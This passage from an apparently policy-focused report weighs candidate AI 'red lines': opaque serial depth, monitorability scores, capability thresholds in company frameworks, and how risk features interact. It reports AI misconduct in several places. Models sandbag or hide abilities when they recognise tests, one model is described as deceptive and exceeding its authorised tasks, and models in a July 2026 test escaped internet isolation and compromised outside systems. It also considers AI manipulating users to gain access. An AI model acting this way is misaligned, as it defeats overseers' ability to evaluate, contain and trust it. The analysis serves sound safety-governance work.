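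They also count test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own parameters while working on a task, because the adjusted parameters can carry hidden information from one step to the next. They find most forms of it much less worrying than latent reasoning. They do not count ordinary retraining between tasks, so a model that its developer retrained every night would keep the same depth, even if nobody had tested the latest version.

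A ban on all learning after release would be too broad, since developers also use updates to repair faults, and preventing a dangerous model from changing does not make it safe. A more workable rule would require new tests whenever the parameters or memory system change, with an exception for urgent repairs. This rule would not require an estimate of how unstable a model is, but the tests would have to be quick enough to repeat, which is hard if the model learns continuously.

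### Which measure could carry a number?

The table applies the five tests to each measure.

| Measure | Can people measure it? | Known before harm? | Tracks danger? | Hard to game? | Lasting meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Yes, once the law picks total or active | Yes, before training | Poorly | No | No, as small models keep improving |
| Share of computation explained | Not on any agreed scale | After training | Unclear | Doubtful | No, as the tools change |
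| Monitorability score | Yes, for a fixed monitor and set of tasks | Before release | Fairly well, for hidden misbehaviour | Only if kept out of training | Only with the same monitor and tasks |
| Opaque serial depth | Yes, for familiar designs | Yes, before training | Only the room for hidden reasoning | Fairly, if inspectors see the design and training plan | Better than the others |
| Change since the last test | Yes, for parameters | Yes | Weakly | Fairly, if it covers memory | Yes |

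Opaque serial depth is the only one of these measures that could support a fixed limit today, mainly because there is a wide gap between the depths of models that reason in text and those that use long latent reasoning. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, would have a depth of about 4.5 million if it took 1,000 steps of latent reasoning. A limit of 100,000 would be one forty-fifth of that and nearly six times the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text, so disagreements about how to count a layer would rarely change which side of the limit a model falls on. But looped models could fill the gap, and DiffusionGemma's legality would depend on whether its internal states count as readable.

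Sheffield and colleagues ask companies to track and report depth but do not propose a cap. A cap would in effect ban a type of design, and it would not have prevented the decline in monitorability so far. Pachocki says the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the cause, but a limit high enough to be uncontroversial would easily have allowed Astra.

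A minimum monitorability score could catch such a model, and OpenAI's proposal for common limits makes better monitoring a condition for going further. The score would need a named monitor, a secret set of tasks and a way to check that developers had not trained on those tasks. Nobody has yet shown what score is high enough, because a monitor that catches 95% of silent shortcuts in a test may do much worse against a model that has learned what the monitor detects.

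## Can limits rest on dangerous abilities themselves?

Training compute, loss, breadth and opacity are proxies for danger. An evaluator can also test for a dangerous ability directly, for instance by checking whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. A limit on that ability would apply to a small specialised model as well as a large general one, and cheaper training would not weaken it. Several leading companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies, so there is a record of what they did when their models approached those thresholds.

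### From a threat to a decision

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind tests for abilities that people could misuse. The process has five steps:

1. Researchers build a threat model, a realistic account of who might use AI to cause severe harm, what help they would need from it and how much damage would follow.
2. They set a capability threshold at the point where this misuse becomes possible.
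3. They choose tasks that represent the ability and decide which score on those tasks corresponds to the threshold.
4. Evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They may give the model tools, train it further or let it try many times.
5. The company decides what to do. If the model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. If it scores above, the company adds safeguards and asks a team of testers to try to defeat them.

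In a 2024 sketch for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky called such abilities tripwires because an AI that develops one needs new safeguards.

A developer can run the tests only after creating a model, so it may not learn of a dangerous ability until the model already has it. Google DeepMind tries to prepare by forecasting when its models will reach a threshold. Its approach also assumes that abilities will not make large jumps while compute and research effort grow gradually. If an ability did jump, a model could go from well below a threshold to well above it between two rounds of testing.

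### What the thresholds say

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons applies to AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, with a serious potential for catastrophe. A basic background might be an undergraduate science degree. The policy does not specify how much help is significant.

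The second threshold applies to AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic specifies that the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the experts it replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic compares the team's chances with those it would have in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as models improve, as it would if each new model were compared only with the last.

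These definitions make the second threshold clearer, but testing it in full would require a team to build the weapon, which nobody can do safely. Evaluators therefore have to test parts of the work and judge what the results imply for the whole.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of the few numerical thresholds set by a company. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself requires a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace must last for several months. Two evaluators could measure the time and still disagree about what counts as a generational improvement.

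Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it.

### How precise are they?

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that does not mention a practice gets 0% for it, and one that sets it out in exemplary detail gets 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

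Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating their capability thresholds in numbers. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Scores were higher for stating thresholds in words, at 50% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and 25% for Google DeepMind. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. A company could therefore agree that a model had crossed a threshold and still have no fixed standard for deciding whether it was safe to release.

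xAI's framework mentions "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". That is precise, but it describes the harm and not the ability, and an evaluator can't count deaths before a model's release.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company could score well with a threshold far too high to prevent harm. They also read only the frameworks, and a company may be doing more or less than it has written down. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

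Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis, the part that includes thresholds. They suggest that companies could borrow better governance from other industries, whereas good methods for setting AI thresholds may not exist yet.

### A proposed number for uplift

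Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose such a number in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They recommend setting thresholds well below the point of severe harm, to leave a margin for errors in testing. They also recommend testing some models without their safeguards, because users can often bypass them or remove them with further training.

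Their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons relies on uplift studies, in which one group of people plans a fictitious attack using the internet and another uses the internet and the model. Experts then grade the plans. The risk is intolerable if the model raises the attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points, or raises the accuracy or completeness of the plan by 25 points. For ratings on other scales, the threshold is halfway between a novice's rating and an expert's.

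A limit of 25 percentage points on how much a model can raise an attacker's chance of success is much easier to apply than "meaningful uplift", but it could miss a large increase in risk. If an attack has five stages and an unaided attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 74%, the overall chance rises to 0.74⁵, or about 22%. The attacker is then about seven times as likely to succeed, but neither the overall chance nor the chance at any stage has risen by 25 points. For a rare catastrophe, a limit on the ratio of the aided chance to the unaided chance would be safer, although evaluators would need large studies to estimate it when the unaided chance is small.

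Raman and colleagues call the recommendation provisional and note that 25 points roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds because reliable estimates of such rare events might not be available until after one has happened.

### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed under fair conditions. Showing that it lacks the ability is harder, because a failure may mean only that they did not try the right method. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

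A model's best performance can be much better than its tested performance. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will probably fail a test that allows only one, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An attacker who can recognise a right answer would benefit from every extra attempt.

Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind. These tests either did not let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or did not prompt it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. The policy had also called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company said it could not confidently predict whether a model had that buffer.

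People also find new ways to use a model after its release. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies, and seven scored 10% or less on considering how later training or new tools might raise a model's abilities. Five scored zero on explaining how their testers' efforts compared with a real attacker's.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. In a hypothetical uplift study with 50 people in each group, 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it. The measured uplift is ten points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 27. The study therefore neither shows that the model helps nor rules out an uplift above the Berkeley threshold of 25 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 2 and 18 points, which would rule out an uplift above the threshold.

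Raman and colleagues discuss two ways to judge such a result, comparing the threshold with the average uplift or with the upper end of the interval. The smaller study passes if judged by the average but fails if judged by the upper end. They recommend a larger study whenever the interval includes the threshold. Under a rule that used only the average, a company could save money by running a small study and hope that the average fell below the threshold by chance.

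### Models that recognise a test

Strategic awareness, another of von Wendt's risk features, lets a system take account of itself in its plans. Researchers usually test a narrower ability, situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Raman and colleagues describe one such test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Some of its questions check whether the model can distinguish test prompts from those in ordinary use.

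Knowing that a test is under way is different from planning around it. Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to von Wendt's meaning with its levels of instrumental reasoning. This is reasoning about the steps that would help a system reach its goals. But the company calls these levels exploratory and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, does not say how much risk it would accept from a model that reached them.

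A model that recognises a test may perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Researchers have demonstrated both in experiments. This weakens every other test, because evaluators can no longer assume that a low score reflects low ability or that good behaviour will continue after release.

If models can hide abilities during tests, this mainly weakens attempts to rule an ability out. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test misses the ability in 5% of the models that have it, and models without it always score low. A low score then cuts the chance to about 1%. If a model with the ability would also recognise the test and hide the ability half the time, the same low score would cut the chance only to about 12%. A high score would still show that the model has the ability.

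Raman and colleagues propose a threshold for this problem too. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk once it can tell testing from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. Guessing would give 50% on average. The test needs plenty of questions, since a model that guessed would still reach 60% on a 100-question test about 3% of the time.

Raman and colleagues have less confidence in this number than in their general rule that no model should be able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently. A model that already recognised tests could answer these questions at random and keep scoring 50%. The threshold therefore works best on models that are not yet hiding anything. They recommend testing often during training to catch the ability early.

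The problem persists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often, and may be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

### When models came near the lines

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of ability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

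This system faced its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to be released under the existing ASL-2 safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. So it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including filters that block dangerous exchanges and better protection against model theft.

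Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, but the rule still worked because it required the company to show that the ability was absent. If the rule had required proof that the ability was present, Anthropic could have released the model with the old safeguards. However, about a week before the release, Anthropic had slightly relaxed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

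By February 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version keeps capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. By this report's definition, the thresholds then stopped being red lines, because Anthropic could cross one without first meeting the safety standard it recommends.

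Google DeepMind changed the thresholds themselves. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, both from 2025.

| Danger | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Named "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

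A model that doubled the pace of AI research would have matched the example in the old version. Under the new version, Google DeepMind has to decide whether doubling is substantial. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had learned that the old numbers were bad or wanted more freedom.

xAI went further and removed its line. A draft of its framework in February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. The draft was not yet a binding promise, and the timing doesn't prove that Grok 4 caused the change. Still, a threshold that disappears a month after a model passes it has not limited anything.

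In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The limit held, at least for release, but it concerned how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do, so it was not a capability threshold in the usual sense. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

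*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared that month that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic was no longer required to pause under its own policy, but it had kept the option when it dropped that requirement.

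A pause in general release doesn't stop a company from training models or using them itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down instead. Yet Anthropic says in its policy that it expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned AI to be greatest, in the near term, inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does much less to prevent such sabotage.

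### What a vague threshold can still do

Defenders of these policies can reply that an imprecise threshold can still be useful, because it forces a company to make a decision and write it down. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company must discuss whether it thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision, and at least 200 employees see the full report. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and an independent trust must approve it.

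Outsiders can dispute whether a company's models have crossed a threshold only if the company has stated that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

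Written promises can also have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. They conclude that the frameworks they studied are better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

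The company that wrote the threshold can still decide to cross it, though the defenders are right that a recorded decision is better than an unrecorded one. A government setting a red line would have to choose who judges the tests and who bears the burden of proof. In a 2024 survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. The burden of proof may matter more than the red line's wording. If regulators must prove that a dangerous ability is present, a model that hides the ability will pass. Requiring developers to prove that it is absent will stop more models as abilities become harder to rule out, and could eventually stop every advanced model, including safe ones.

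## How do the features affect one another?

Risk features can affect one another in at least four ways: one can cause another, replace it, multiply its effect or hide it from inspectors. For example, a model that can break into servers does no damage while it has no connection to one, and a model with full access to a company's network can do little with it if it can't write working code. A regulator who measures each feature separately will misjudge systems like these.

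### Ability, inclination and access

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, traces the harm an AI system does back through a chain of causes. Harm comes from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do). Affordances include internet access and a large number of users. Further back in the chain are the network's internal structure, the compute and data used to produce it, and the decisions of developers and governments.

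They distinguish three senses in which a system "can" do something:

- Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do in any surroundings. A chatbot whose files sit in storage, with no computer running it, still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the access it has.
- Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining more access for itself. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

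Von Wendt's features lie at different points on this chain. Training compute comes near the start, complexity and opacity describe the network's structure, and breadth describes its capabilities. None of his features is an affordance.

### Features that cause one another

Larger models need more compute to train. By the formula C = 6ND, a developer who wants ten times as many parameters and keeps the same training text needs ten times the compute. More compute also makes it possible to train on more text, and a larger network that has learned from more varied text is usually competent in more domains. Sharkey and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in AI abilities to growth in size, data and compute together. A law that treated compute, size and breadth as three separate dangers would partly count the same decision three times.

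What a limit can achieve also depends on which features drive the others. A cap on compute also limits size and breadth, at least until training methods improve. Under a cap on size, a developer can still use the same amount of compute to train on more text.

A more capable AI system can also gain more access. Companies have reason to connect a more competent assistant to more of their systems, and in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect growing economic and strategic pressure to do so. Thieves also have more reason to steal a capable model, and such a model may be better at copying itself to other computers. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as independent in principle, but warn that theft and escape could make both increase together in very capable systems.

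### Features that replace one another

Developers can often produce the same ability in different ways. Reinforcement learning made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss, and letting a model reason longer when it is used can substitute for a larger training run. Some substitutes take very little compute. Sharkey and colleagues cite UL2R, a 2022 method in which a developer briefly trains an existing language model further on a different mix of training objectives. It greatly improved performance on some tasks for 0.1% to 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

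A user can give a model new abilities without training it. A model that knows little about hacking may learn enough to do it from a hacking tool's manual in its prompt or in a database it can search. Its training compute, size and loss stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole AI system, including its prompts and databases, and to re-examine it when these change. *Beyond Training* describes a similar proposal by the researcher Watson, who wants policymakers to consider the compute a model uses when it runs and the software around it, as well as its training compute.

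The effect of a limit depends on the price of the nearest substitute. Suppose a company could raise its model's capability score by ten points with either $10 million of extra pretraining or $12 million of extra reinforcement learning. A ban on the extra pretraining would cost the company $2 million, and the score would rise anyway. If the reinforcement learning cost $500 million, the same ban might keep the score from rising. Regulators rarely know these prices, which change as researchers find new methods.

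### Features that multiply

Two features multiply when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as with ability and autonomy. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it.

| Model's success at each step | One step, then a person checks | 20 steps without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

The better model leads by nine percentage points when a person checks each step and by 70 when nobody does. An inspector who tested only single steps would see little difference between the two models, even though they perform very differently when working independently.

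Sharkey and colleagues expected a similar effect from scaffolding, which is software that passes a model's output to another copy of it or to a different model so that they can work together. When they wrote, models were too unreliable to make full use of it. They thought slightly more capable models might manage to, and that this could vastly increase what the models could do in practice. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, cite a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. This shows that organising agents into a team can add a lot, but researchers would have to give strong and weak models the same scaffolding to find out whether it helps strong models more.

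Access multiplies the effect of ability too. Suppose a model would succeed at a harmful act in 40% of attempts, would attempt it in one run out of 1,000, and has the access it needs in 10% of runs. If these are independent, it does harm in

0.4 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00004

of its runs, or 40 in a million. If any of the three numbers is zero, there is no harm. Doubling the success rate to 80% doubles the harm to 80 runs in a million. But if the more capable model can also obtain access for itself, and so has it in half of its runs, the figure is 400.

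Stix and colleagues, who also work at Apollo Research, point out that companies usually set a separate threshold for each ability, which doesn't cover a system with moderate levels of two abilities that are dangerous together. They find no consensus on which abilities, in what combinations and at what levels, would let an AI escape human control. They therefore propose that policymakers start with where people use the system, what access it has, and what it is permitted to do with that access. For example, an AI that transcribes old documents for an army needs no connection to a targeting system.

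*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) warns against basing such rules on a list of tools, because a single tool can allow many actions. It recommends classifying agents by actions such as running code or changing permissions.

Limits on access are practical because they don't require anyone to know exactly what a model can do. But they only work if the system stays within them, and Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might manipulate its users into giving it more access. They also govern how people use a system, so they can't replace a red line on building it.

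### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on two system features that are dangerous mainly in combination. He set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others, and people have little slack and no time to pause.

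| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, linear interactions | Most manufacturing | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear plant |

When a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four things failed together. Three had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

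A language model that answers one person's questions is complex but loosely coupled, because the person can ignore a strange answer. If a company lets the same model change the software on thousands of computers within seconds, while other AI agents react to each change, a mistake can spread before anyone understands it. The model is no more complex than before, and its parameter count is the same. Von Wendt describes something close to coupling when he writes that faster systems leave people less time to correct them, but he lists speed under computing power. Stix and colleagues use Perrow's idea to identify high-stakes deployments, where a malfunction could do severe damage and could cascade because the system is complex and there is little time to intervene.

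Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which ones, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow himself did not count Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines whether evidence could disprove the theory, since a plant with a perfect record might still have an accident later.

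Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that the two features raise risk but reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable and that people should therefore not build the most dangerous ones. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A company could loosen the coupling of an AI agent by delaying its changes or limiting how many computers it can change at once.

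Researchers have rarely tested normal accident theory. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that there had been very few tests since 1984. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 American oil refineries over five years and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf links resources to coupling because budget cuts can remove slack. This supports the view that coupling matters, but a link between resources and releases can't show that coupling and complexity multiply.

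For AI, the theory is useful mainly as a guide to what inspectors should look for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who applies the theory to a particular deployment must explain which interactions they mean.

### What opacity hides

Opacity makes inspectors less certain about a system's other features, though it harms nobody directly. Tests alone can't rule out an ability, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a readable network might show whether the system has it. For example, if inspectors could see that the network contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a biological weapon.

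Suppose that AI systems become dangerous above 60 points on some ability scale, and that inspectors' best estimate for each of two models is 50. They understand the first model well enough to place its ability between 45 and 55. The second is opaque, and its ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70. The first model is safe by this measure, while the second has a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the best estimate for both were 20, with the same margins, the second model's opacity would not matter. A limit on opacity therefore makes most sense for models that are already close to a dangerous level of ability.

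Opacity can also distort the estimate, as in Google's training run, where the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts while probably taking more. If the most capable models also did badly on tests on purpose, they might have the lowest scores in a comparison.

### Is an AI dangerous without access to the world?

Von Wendt left internet access off his list because, he argued, an AI that would be dangerous with it is also dangerous without it, since someone could connect the AI by accident or on purpose without changing it. People likewise consider dynamite dangerous even without a burning match beside it. He considered containment by restricting access inherently insecure.

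A commenter on *Where are the red lines for AI?* replied that the comparison with dynamite fails. Dynamite can explode as soon as it leaves the factory and then stays mostly inert, whereas a learning system starts without the power to do great harm and acquires it through long interaction with the world. The commenter thought that training with rich real-world inputs and outputs would produce especially dangerous abilities, and that continuing to connect learning systems to more internet channels, sensors and machines would create something prone to cascading failures.

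Von Wendt answered that he had used dynamite only to argue that an AI which is dangerous with access should also count as dangerous without it, not as a model of how AI works. The two were partly discussing different stages, since von Wendt wanted to know how to judge a finished system and the commenter was describing how a system becomes dangerous. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, von Wendt would judge a system by its absolute capabilities, while the commenter argued that access during training increases them.

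A recent incident strongly supports von Wendt's argument about containment. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Before the models escaped, access to an outside company's systems was one of their reachable capabilities but not one of their contextual ones. An inspector who considered only the access OpenAI intended would have underestimated the danger. The models were running with reduced safeguards and used weaknesses in shared infrastructure, so the incident doesn't prove that stricter isolation would fail.

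The commenter's view also fits part of how developers now train agents, since models in reinforcement learning often practise using tools, though they can do so in a closed test environment. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model's absolute capabilities can grow a great deal while it trains on a fixed body of text and can do nothing except predict the next token. A system can therefore become dangerous with very little contact with the world. The commenter's view is better supported for online training, in which a system learns from its own actions as it takes them. If it trains in the real world, it can do harm before training is over. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review any decision to use online training.

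Von Wendt's principle needs a limit, because almost any system is dangerous with enough access. A program that picks random numbers would be dangerous if someone let it launch nuclear missiles. A law that judged systems by what they could do with access would have to specify which access to assume. It might assume an internet connection and ordinary software tools, and separately ban giving systems control of weapons.

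### Why past models cannot separate the effects

Researchers could try to learn how much each feature matters by comparing many existing models, but the features have grown together. If a developer increases parameters and training text in equal proportion, 100 times the compute gives ten times as much of each, and the new model will usually be broader as well. If newer models are more dangerous, any of these changes could be the reason.

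A standard method is regression, which looks for the numbers b that best fit an equation such as

danger = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ might be size and x₂ breadth. The standard error of b₁ shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. If the two features have a correlation of r, the standard error is larger than it would be for uncorrelated features by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

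If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each estimated effect is 1/√0.0975, or about 3.2, times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, so researchers would need about ten times as many models to get the same precision. With 77 models, the number in Ruan and colleagues' work on benchmarks, they could estimate each effect about as precisely as with seven or eight models whose features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is about 7 times as large.

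Interactions are even harder to detect. To test whether size and breadth multiply each other's effects, researchers would add a term b₃x₁x₂ to the equation. But when x₁ and x₂ are almost the same, their product is almost the same as x₁². If both features follow a bell curve and researchers measure them from their averages, a correlation of 0.95 between the features produces a correlation of 0.97 between the product and the square. Researchers could then hardly tell from the data whether size makes breadth more dangerous or whether size alone becomes dangerous at an increasing rate. A limit on breadth would help in the first case but might be useless in the second.

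Researchers also have no direct measure of danger for the left side of the equation, so they have to use test results or reports of accidents and near misses. Perrow writes that accident investigators often blame conditions A and B because they found them at the site, without checking the plants that had A and B but no accident. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a comparable disaster, because other necessary conditions were missing, such as a wind blowing towards people who had received no warning. To learn from the OpenAI incident, researchers would likewise need to know how often equally capable models with similar access stayed within the bounds set for them.

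### Models that break the pattern

Some pairs of models show that one feature can change without the others. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal loss but different later training. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B are almost the same size but differ in breadth. DeepSeek-R1 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took only about a tenth of the training compute. These pairs can't show how much each feature matters, because the models in a pair often also differ in their training data and methods.

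An experiment can change one feature at a time. This is fairly easy for features that developers add after training, since they can run the same model with and without tools, or alone and in a team. Each new combination of size and training data, however, requires training another model. Testing von Wendt's seven features at a high and a low level, in every combination, would take 128 (2⁷) systems. A laboratory might afford to train that many small models, but not that many near the frontier.

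Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured one interaction. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is variance as a share of total error. A small model with an error of 0.4, of which 0.1 is variance, would have an incoherence of 25%. A larger model with an error of 0.2 and the same variance would have an incoherence of 50%. The larger model makes fewer errors, but its errors are harder to anticipate.

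In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, although this trend was noisy. The effect of size on predictability therefore seems to depend on task difficulty, which may be why it has been hard to settle whether larger models are generally more or less predictable.

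When Hägele and colleagues had a model answer the same question many times, its longer chains of reasoning produced more incoherent errors than its shorter ones. But when they allowed models to reason for longer, incoherence fell. A regulator who knew only the first result might have capped reasoning time and made the models less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI will sometimes fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents and will less often consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from older models and from tasks such as multiple-choice questions and programming problems. The OpenAI incident fits their prediction poorly, because the models carried out a connected series of steps and OpenAI described them as persistent and collaborative.

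Engineers can also look for dangerous interactions without estimating their size. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering to study how safeguards such as input filters, output monitors and identity checks work together. Some combinations might produce behaviour that nobody would find by examining each safeguard separately. Engineers can use the method to identify combinations worth preventing, but not to determine how much ability is safe with a given amount of access. For that, researchers would have to vary ability, autonomy, access and opacity separately and measure harmful behaviour under each combination.

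## How can several features be joined in one rule?

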